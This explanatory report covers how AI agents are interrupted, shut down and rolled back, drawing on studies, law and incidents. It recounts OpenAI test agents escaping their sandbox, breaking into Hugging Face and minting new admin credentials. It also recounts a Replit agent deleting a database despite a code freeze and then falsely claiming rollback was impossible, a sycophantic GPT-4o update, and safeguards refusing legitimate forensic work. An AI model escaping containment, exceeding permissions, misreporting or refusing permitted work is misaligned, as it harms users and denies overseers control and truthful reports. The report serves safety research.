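Redirecting is harder for an agent than halting, because it has to drop part of its plan and keep the rest. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route. Partway through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition.

After a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed the revised task within 30 further actions in about 55% of cases, while Mistral Large 3 did so in about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. After a correction, Opus again succeeded more than half the time.

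Zou and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then changes the starting point. The agent may acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form and report times for the wrong journey. Similarly, if the shop's manager had told her agent to leave relatives alone, it could have agreed and still carried on through the list of "duplicates" it had already drawn up.

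The success rates do not isolate the effect of redirection, because Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the new information, not with agents that had the right instructions from the start. Some tasks would have failed anyway. An added requirement rarely caused a task to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. This happened one to five times per model. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

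Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested models on mathematics and programming problems, without tools. When new information arrived late in a model's reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In roughly 80% of the errors after an update, the model had failed to check the new information and work it into its solution. Adding a short instruction removed the loss on easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder mathematics problems and on programming.

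Some models that were ordered to stop thinking and answer early continued their reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times longer. Wu and colleagues mainly tested fairly small models with public weights, because the interfaces of the leading commercial models did not allow interruptions during reasoning.

If an agent is already doing something harmful, halting it and restarting it with corrected instructions is safer than sending a correction and hoping the agent applies it everywhere. The person restarting it should also clear out plans and half-completed forms based on the old instructions. Sending a correction while the agent runs is more useful when the agent is doing no harm and someone can check its next few actions.

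## Can someone outside the agent stop it in time?

Someone outside an AI agent can usually stop part of what it is doing within minutes, with or without its cooperation. Stopping everything takes longer because the agent's program, accounts and model often belong to different companies. People can also be slow to order a stop. In June 2026, monitoring software at OpenAI flagged agents' activity in a security test, and staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Apart from a short pause, the tests ran for another three weeks, during which agents broke into another company.

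### Ways to stop an agent from outside

An agent's model only produces output. To send an e-mail, it writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries the request out. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez argues that this is where people can impose a stop, because ordinary security measures work on an ordinary program whatever the model writes. The main options are:

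| Stop | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | Scheduled jobs and other agents it started elsewhere |
| Revoke its passwords and keys | Whoever runs the systems they open | Requests those systems have already accepted, and access through other keys |
| Close its account with an outside service | That service | Orders, payments and messages it has already sent |
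| Cut its network connection | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The program itself, and jobs on the far side of the cut |
| Withdraw the model | The model's developer | The program, and any commands the model has already given it |
| Cut the power | The data centre | Everything on other machines |

A developer can withdraw a model only if it controls every copy. If anyone can download the model, its developer cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

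In the online shop, revoking the agent's database password could have stopped the main program and the stray batch job at once, as long as both used that password and the database also closed connections that were already open. If the shop's checkout used the same password, revoking it would also have stopped sales, so an agent is less disruptive to stop when it has its own password.

An abrupt stop can also leave work half done, such as a transfer that has withdrawn money but not deposited it. A database can prevent this by treating both changes as one transaction, which either finishes or has no effect, but a transaction can't include an e-mail or a courier booking. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs engineers need for the repair.

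If the harm is slow, it is better to block new work, let the current step finish, and then end the program and its scheduled jobs. But if the agent is wiping the customer table, it is better to stop it immediately, even if that leaves the current step half finished.

### From escalators to agents

Perez describes what it takes to stop an escalator, a process plant, a train and an AI agent. An escalator can simply be stopped, but a process plant has to be shut down in sequence. Stopping one train affects the trains around it, so a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers have to manage the rest of the line. Stopping an agent can involve all these difficulties, and the agent may also work around the stop.

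People may need to know that they are allowed to stop a machine. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. One incident is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but telling people they can use the stop could be a cheap improvement.

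The person who notices a problem often has no authority to stop the machine. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Under a similar rule, the shop's clerk could have called an engineer authorized to halt the agent without waiting for the manager. That could have saved up to 15 minutes and prevented up to 600 wrong merges.

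With agents, even the manager may not control enough of the system. The company using an agent can end its program but not withdraw its model, and the model's developer has the opposite problem. Perez compares this with containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers had to cooperate, and one participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything because people would quit.

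### How Hugging Face stopped agents it could not identify

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help with their test tasks.

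OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and most of the dates below come from its later technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date Hugging Face cut off access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity. Staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5 July | After a crash, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server. It takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
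| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the main model involved. |

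Hugging Face stopped the intrusion two days after the agents reached its production systems, and a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company closed the weakness the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It did this without knowing which model was behind the attack or what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) later quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

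Two days is still a long time for a program that can act every few seconds. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend slowed its response.

Hugging Face had contained the damage to its own systems, but only OpenAI could halt the agents. OpenAI's security tests kept running for six more days, and on 19 July test agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents on 13 July, it could have called OpenAI that day.

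OpenAI had the power to stop the tests on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp in early July how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another, and some early signals could have triggered a faster response. This is a company's account of its own failure, so it may understate that failure, but it is unflattering. The dates it gives for the intrusion also fit Hugging Face's disclosure, which came out before either company knew of the connection.

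The partial stop on 5 July did not last. OpenAI had replaced the server and blocked the weakness it knew about, but agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials, so revoking their existing ones would have achieved little.

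Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the tests at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI then needed several days to find everything it wanted to shut down. It reported on 23 July that it had ended all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

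Hugging Face also found that its response depended on other companies. It wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran a downloadable model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. A company that plans to use AI in its recovery should check beforehand that the AI will not block such requests.

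### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study whether and how AI systems that cause harm come to a stop. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents independently, and settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

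In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing interrupted the system or the harm. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop an agent, because a case will probably never reach the database if a company stops the agent before it does any damage. Suppose AI systems misbehave 1,000 times, and people stop them before any damage in 900 of those cases. The other 100 make the news, and in 80 of those nobody stops the system. The database would show no stop in 80% of cases, when the true figure was 8%.

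Some harms also happen too quickly to interrupt. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

He also asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had one available. Of those, 506 lacked the legal authority to order or carry out a stop, and 126 lacked the technology.

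That four-to-one ratio is fragile. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of incidents. He had also told them to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was detecting deepfakes would get a very different result, and Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this rule.

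The pattern reverses for agents, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the database contains very little evidence about agents that edit files or manage accounts. Someone stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agents, compared with 18% for AI tools that did not act by themselves, but Perez warns that the models' judgements of autonomy were among the least reliable.

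This data ends in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's decision on 27 June would presumably belong with the 340 incidents in which someone had a way to stop the agent and did not use it. Better technology or clearer legal powers might not have changed that decision.

### Stopping a model that people depend on

The Fable 5 withdrawal shows how quickly a developer can stop a model and how long it may take to start it again. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards against misuse. Only selected organizations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

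Anthropic said that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could not limit the shutdown to some users because it could not sort them by nationality. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., so it took Anthropic at most about seven hours.

The government was concerned about a method of getting around the safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic trained software to block the method, then restored the models in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

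Withdrawing a model does not shut down the agents that use it. If the online shop's agent had run on Fable 5, its program would have lost the model partway through a task, leaving scheduled jobs and half-finished changes in place. Anthropic's other models remained available, so some customers could switch, but a company that had tested its agent with one model could not be sure how the agent would behave with another.

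The more people depend on a system, the more certain they will want to be before stopping it. Suppose the shop's manager needs an hour to find out whether an alarm is real, and a real fault would cost $6,000 in that time. If the agent only tidies customer records, stopping it for that hour might cost $60, so a 1% chance of a real fault is enough to justify it. If it also takes orders, stopping it might cost $3,000, and the chance would need to be at least 50%. A call from one confused customer might justify the first stop but not the second, so the manager of the order-taking agent would probably leave it running while she investigated. An agent that does well and is given more work can therefore become slower to stop, even though its stop button still works just as well.

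Stops would be less disruptive if they were more selective. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, argues that in June the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that people felt around the world. Lieu was promoting his own bill at the time, but his complaint is reasonable. A government that could restrict one risky use of a model would have less reason to hesitate. The shop could also design its agent so that staff can switch off merging while the agent keeps taking orders.

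Another way is to have a fallback. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to assess patients, authorize payments or supply water. The disruption from stopping the AI then depends on how well the fallback works, so these organizations have to practise using it.

Few companies seem to test how they would handle an incident involving AI. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in regular use. None of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI incident. Eleven said they could not fully reconstruct what their agents had done across different systems. The sample is too small to describe companies in general.

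### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to include a stop button or similar means for a human overseer to interrupt them, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that merges a shop's customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act's original timetable applied this Article 14 duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duty to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

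A company that uses a high-risk system must also suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. But Perez points out that Article 14 gives no public authority the power to press the stop button, and that the Act does not define a safe state. The duty to provide a way to stop the system can also pass to a company that is less able to stop it. For example, a business that puts its own name on another company's system generally takes over the supplier's duties, but the original company may still run the model.

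Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Three of these cover stopping a running system: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on. The survey leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, so it understates authorities' power to stop some kinds of AI, including driverless cars.

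The United States has no general federal law for stopping AI systems, which is why the government used export controls in June. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee.

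The bill might not have required OpenAI to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only certain serious events, and only if they happened outside structured testing. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order and would get an answer within five days, but would have to comply in the meantime. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for ending one.

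## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

Once an AI agent has stopped, its operators can often restore files and database records, and compensate for some payments and bookings with a further action. They can't take back a message that someone has read. A careless rollback can do new damage, for example by erasing a colleague's later work or paying a bill twice.

### A mistaken refund

Suppose the online shop now lets its agent handle returns. The agent misreads an order number and refunds $240 to a customer who has returned nothing. It marks her order as returned, enters the refund in the shop's ledger, tells the payment company to send the money, and emails her that the money is on its way. A bookkeeper notices the mistake the next morning.

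| Effect | Restored, compensated or neither | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order marked as returned | Restored | Nothing |
| Ledger entry | Compensated | Two entries that cancel out |
| $240 payment | Compensated, if the customer pays it back | Her time and trouble, and perhaps a fee |
| E-mail | Neither | She has read it |

The order status meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration: the database has kept the old value, staff have the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The ledger entry does not meet the authority condition, because bookkeeping rules normally forbid staff to erase an entry. Staff instead add an opposite entry for $240, which corrects the balance.

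The shop also lacks the authority to reverse the payment, since the money is now in the customer's account and the shop needs her agreement to get it back. It can't undo the e-mail because she has seen it. The shop can send a correction, but it will come too late if she has already spent the money.

A company that counted the ledger entry and the payment as fully undone would overestimate how much it can recover.

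### Snapshots, checkpoints and version history

A snapshot is a copy of a file, database or computer at one moment. A checkpoint is a snapshot from which an agent can resume its work. A version history records each change and the value it replaced, so staff can reverse one change without undoing the others.

Checkpoints vary widely in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents. Some save only the agent's conversation and its progress through the task. Others save the files in its project folder, and a few save a whole virtual computer, including its running programs. None of them can restore the payment company's records or the customer's inbox.

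The backups a system claims to make can also have gaps. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes. A user who discovers an old mistake, or one in a large file, may find no copy to restore.

Restoring even a complete snapshot erases any work people have done since it was taken. Suppose the shop's agent makes ten wrong changes at once and staff make 30 good changes an hour. After 20 minutes, restoring the earlier snapshot would erase as many good changes as bad ones, and after that it would erase more good changes than bad.

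Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files in which an agent edited one paragraph and a colleague later edited another. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring the whole snapshot removed the agent's edit and erased the colleague's work.
- Restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since saved the colleague's work, but left the agent's edit in place.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's.

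When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person. Each method gave the same result on all four test files, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so this is closer to one test than to four.

They found similar problems with other tools. In one database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but also destroyed that row, so a check that only compared the database with its starting state would have shown a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

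A recovery test should therefore include legitimate work that someone does after the mistake, and check that it survives.

### Compensating transactions and sagas

Databases use all-or-nothing transactions, which work badly for long jobs because other users may have to wait until the job is done. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long job into short transactions that take effect one at a time. If the job can't be completed, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. Programmers now use the same pattern for jobs that involve several services.

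The shop could set up its refunds as a saga:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the order as returned | Put the old status back |
| 2 | Enter the refund in the ledger | Enter the opposite amount |
| 3 | Send the money | Ask the customer to return it |
| 4 | E-mail the customer | None, only a correction |

If the payment company rejects step 3, the software compensates for step 2 and then step 1. The customer never hears about it, because the e-mail comes last. The order matters because if the agent had sent the e-mail first, the customer would be expecting money that wasn't coming.

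The saga would not have caught the mistaken refund, though, because its compensations start when a step fails, and here every step succeeded, but for the wrong customer. Somebody still has to notice the mistake. Once the bookkeeper does, nobody has to work out under pressure what to reverse, because the compensations are already listed.

A compensation can also fail. The customer may refuse to pay the money back or may have closed the account. If another agent saw the order marked as returned and cancelled a delivery of new stock, correcting the order's status still leaves the shop short. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents working at the same time.

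Somebody also has to choose the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to choose the undo operation and fill in its details, since the model may get either wrong. If the agent misread the order number once, it could misread it again while reversing the refund. The *Five-Plane* architecture requires the rule that permits an action to specify its compensation too, so the shop would decide how to reverse a refund before its agent could issue one.

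### Holding actions back

An e-mail can't be undone once it is sent, so it has to be stopped beforehand. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), software between the agent and its tools does this automatically. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then e-mails a confirmation. The software makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, possibly for a fee, but it holds the e-mail and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the e-mail.

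In a test with 1,000 e-mails, the software blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and sent the other 500. This result depends on someone having correctly labelled e-mail as irreversible. The software also doesn't check whether a message makes sense, although a company can add its own check before release. Without that check, the software would have sent the shop's e-mail, because nothing in the refund failed.

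A person could review an agent's actions before they become final. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes saving e-mails as drafts, moving deleted items to a trash folder, and holding chat messages in a review queue. By miclchen's rough estimate, reviewing 20 routine actions would take two to five minutes.

Holding actions back takes the reviewer's time and can cause other problems. An urgent reply may wait an hour for approval. An agent that treats a held e-mail as sent may send a follow-up, which will confuse a recipient who never got the original. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless drafts may stop reading them closely, as people do with other approval requests.

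The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Gmail lets people cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after sending it. That helps someone who spots the wrong address immediately, but the shop's staff took 50 minutes to notice the wrong merges and a night to notice the refund. Holding refunds until the bookkeeper's morning check would have stopped this one, but it would also have made every customer with a genuine return wait until the next day.

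### Sorting tools by what they can undo

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, from R0 to R4, so that a company can decide in advance how much freedom to give an agent. Applied to the shop, they would look like this:

| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Look up an order | Act freely |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Change an order's status | Act, then tell the principal |
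| R2 | Compensation at a known, limited cost | Add a ledger entry | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside organization, or effort without a clear limit | Pay a refund | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recovery | E-mail a customer | Never act alone |

They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that connect agents to outside services. With AI help in drafting the ratings, they put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something were therefore in R4, the irreversible class. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools.

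The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. He put 67 tools in a higher class, meaning harder to undo, and six in a lower one. Agreement was worst for R1, where he accepted only one of the 31 tools the draft had called exactly restorable. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat his ratings as correct answers, and some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change. But a company that let its agent use R1 tools freely would be relying on the most disputed ratings.

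An action's class can also depend on details that aren't in its name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

They also tested whether a guard based on the classes would stop the right actions. The guard asks before any action in R2 or above. Once the agent has read data, the guard also treats any tool that could send information out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, some of which included attacks. The guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one. A simpler rule that asked before every change would have paused 18. The whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as a possible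 way to leak information.

The guard did not reduce approval requests. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Sorting actions by reversibility may help people see why their approval is needed, but there is no evidence here that it would reduce approval fatigue.

Waghmare and Sufi say their results don't establish that the ratings are accurate across the whole list, that the scheme reduces harm in real use, or that recovery is reliable in general. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody observed how an agent or a user would react to a pause. The classes are defined on the assumption that each tool works as requested, so they don't cover damage from a malfunctioning tool. The classes also don't measure severity. An unnecessary thank-you note is in R4, while an R2 action could do serious harm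 before anyone compensates for it.

### How retries and rollbacks repeat actions

People can only undo an action if they know whether it happened. Suppose the shop's agent sends a refund request and the connection drops before the payment company replies. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 workplace tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer, by letting the outside service carry out each action and then cutting the connection before the confirmation arrived. Agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing, they succeeded in only 47% of the cases where they had shown they could do the task. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53% of trials. The main test used two small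 Llama models, but newer commercial models also did worse when the confirmation was missing.

The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. On the three tasks where the service supported these keys, they prevented every duplicate. Most of the other services ignored them, so using keys everywhere reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45% of trials.

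Asking the service whether the action happened is safer than retrying blindly, but it isn't always enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a service may correctly report that no refund has been issued while the original request is still on its way. The agent then needs to know how long a request can take to arrive, or leave the matter to a person.

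Rollback can create the same problem by deleting the agent's record of what it has done. If the agent pays a bill and the operator then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and pays again, even though the bank's records still show the first payment.

An idempotency key may not prevent this, because the agent can make up a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint just before it made a payment to a simulated bank. The agent wrote the request again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The shop could avoid this by having ordinary software create the key from the order number, so the key stays the same however often the agent restarts.

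Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues built 96 test jobs involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the agent's record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 jobs when the agent acted before recording the action, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded the action first, because it skipped something it had never done. The researchers caused the failure at the worst possible moment, so the results don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. The solution has to involve the outside service, which could, for example, recognize repeated requests.

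Restoring an earlier state can also bring back permissions that were used up or revoked. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, the agent uses it, and someone then restores the agent to the moment before. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent could reuse the approval for a different customer if the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. Similarly, if the shop withdraws its agent's access on Tuesday and then restores Monday's copy of the permissions database, the agent may get its access back.

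A rollback may also leave an agent with a mixture of old and new information. For example, an agent might fix a fault in a program and note that the tests passed. If the operator then restores the program's earlier files but keeps the agent's notes, the agent may release the faulty version, believing it passed the tests.

Before restarting a restored agent, the operator should compare the agent's records with those of the bank, the mail server and any other outside service it has used since the checkpoint. The operator should also withdraw any permission that has been used or revoked since then, and repeat any tests whose results may no longer apply.

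### Harms that no backup reaches

Disclosure is the simplest example of an action that can't be undone. If the agent posts a customer's address in a public chat, the shop can delete the message but can't make people who read it forget the address. Restoring data doesn't help, because none was lost. Miclchen notes that a calendar invitation may have revealed its title and description before it was cancelled.

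A record that is wrong for only a few hours can lead to physical injury. Suppose a clinic's agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's file in the morning, and the clinic restores the file exactly in the evening. If a doctor prescribed penicillin in the meantime, the patient may be in hospital. A measure of recovery based only on the data would miss this harm.

Decisions that other people make based on an agent's actions are also hard to reverse. A lender might reject a mortgage application because an agent has entered a debt under the wrong name. The lender can correct the record and reconsider the next day, but the seller may have accepted another offer by then. The longer a false record stays uncorrected, the more people may act on it, and an organization may not know who they are.

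Money can compensate for some of these harms, but the person who receives it may not think it is enough. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action is compensable if the principal accepts the remaining difference. In the refund case, the principal is the shop, which may be satisfied with a $20 voucher for a customer whose address it has published, even if the customer is not. A company that judges its own compensation is likely to consider more of its agent's mistakes recoverable than the people affected would.

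### Withdrawing a faulty model

Sometimes the fault is in a new version of the model. A developer that has kept the previous version can switch users back to it, as a software team rolls back a bad release.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

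The rollback changed the model's later responses but did not undo what people had already read or decided on its advice over the weekend. If a faulty model has been running an agent, the company using that agent still has to find and repair the agent's changes to files and accounts after the rollback.

Restoring an agent's previous version may not correct a mistake if the agent's memory still contains it. If a faulty version saved the note "customers at the same address are duplicates", the restored version may read that note and make the same mistake. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or built a routine around it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad memory.

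*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. That count may overstate how common rollback is, because it combines correcting an agent's memory, reversing a half-finished job and undoing effects on the outside world. The search specifically targeted rollback and related topics, so the low count is unlikely to be just an oversight. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

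## What happened when AI agents deleted data they should have kept?

In two widely reported cases, the data was recovered. An agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. In October 2026 a newspaper blamed an agent for destroying the finished edit of a Swedish television season, but the broadcaster concluded that human error was the cause. That edit is lost. In all three cases, somebody was wrong about what they could recover.

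### Replit and the "impossible" rollback

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software start-ups, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the business community he was building the app for, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

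The agent made changes anyway. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on the app could reach the real records. After some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day, and the agent admitted to it when he asked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It isn't clear how long the records had been missing. The commands had finished by the time he found out, so he could not halt them.

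A false claim by the agent nearly prevented the recovery, according to SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering "any database changes". Lemkin tried it despite the agent's advice, and his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, report both the agent's claim and the discovery that "the rollback did work".

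Press accounts disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit. Both could be describing the same event, since Replit lets customers start a rollback. Vanlightly says that Lemkin performed the rollback himself.

The freeze probably limited how much good work the rollback erased, because nobody was supposed to be changing anything.

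Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July. The company began separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent access to its internal documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Customers can now also restore a live database to an earlier point in time. According to Replit's *Data recovery* guide, the Core plan keeps seven days of history. A customer who noticed a deletion later than that would need another backup.

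### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still trying to recover. Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

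Cursor supplied the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not operate Cursor. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about its part, so the reconstruction relies on accounts from Crane and Railway.

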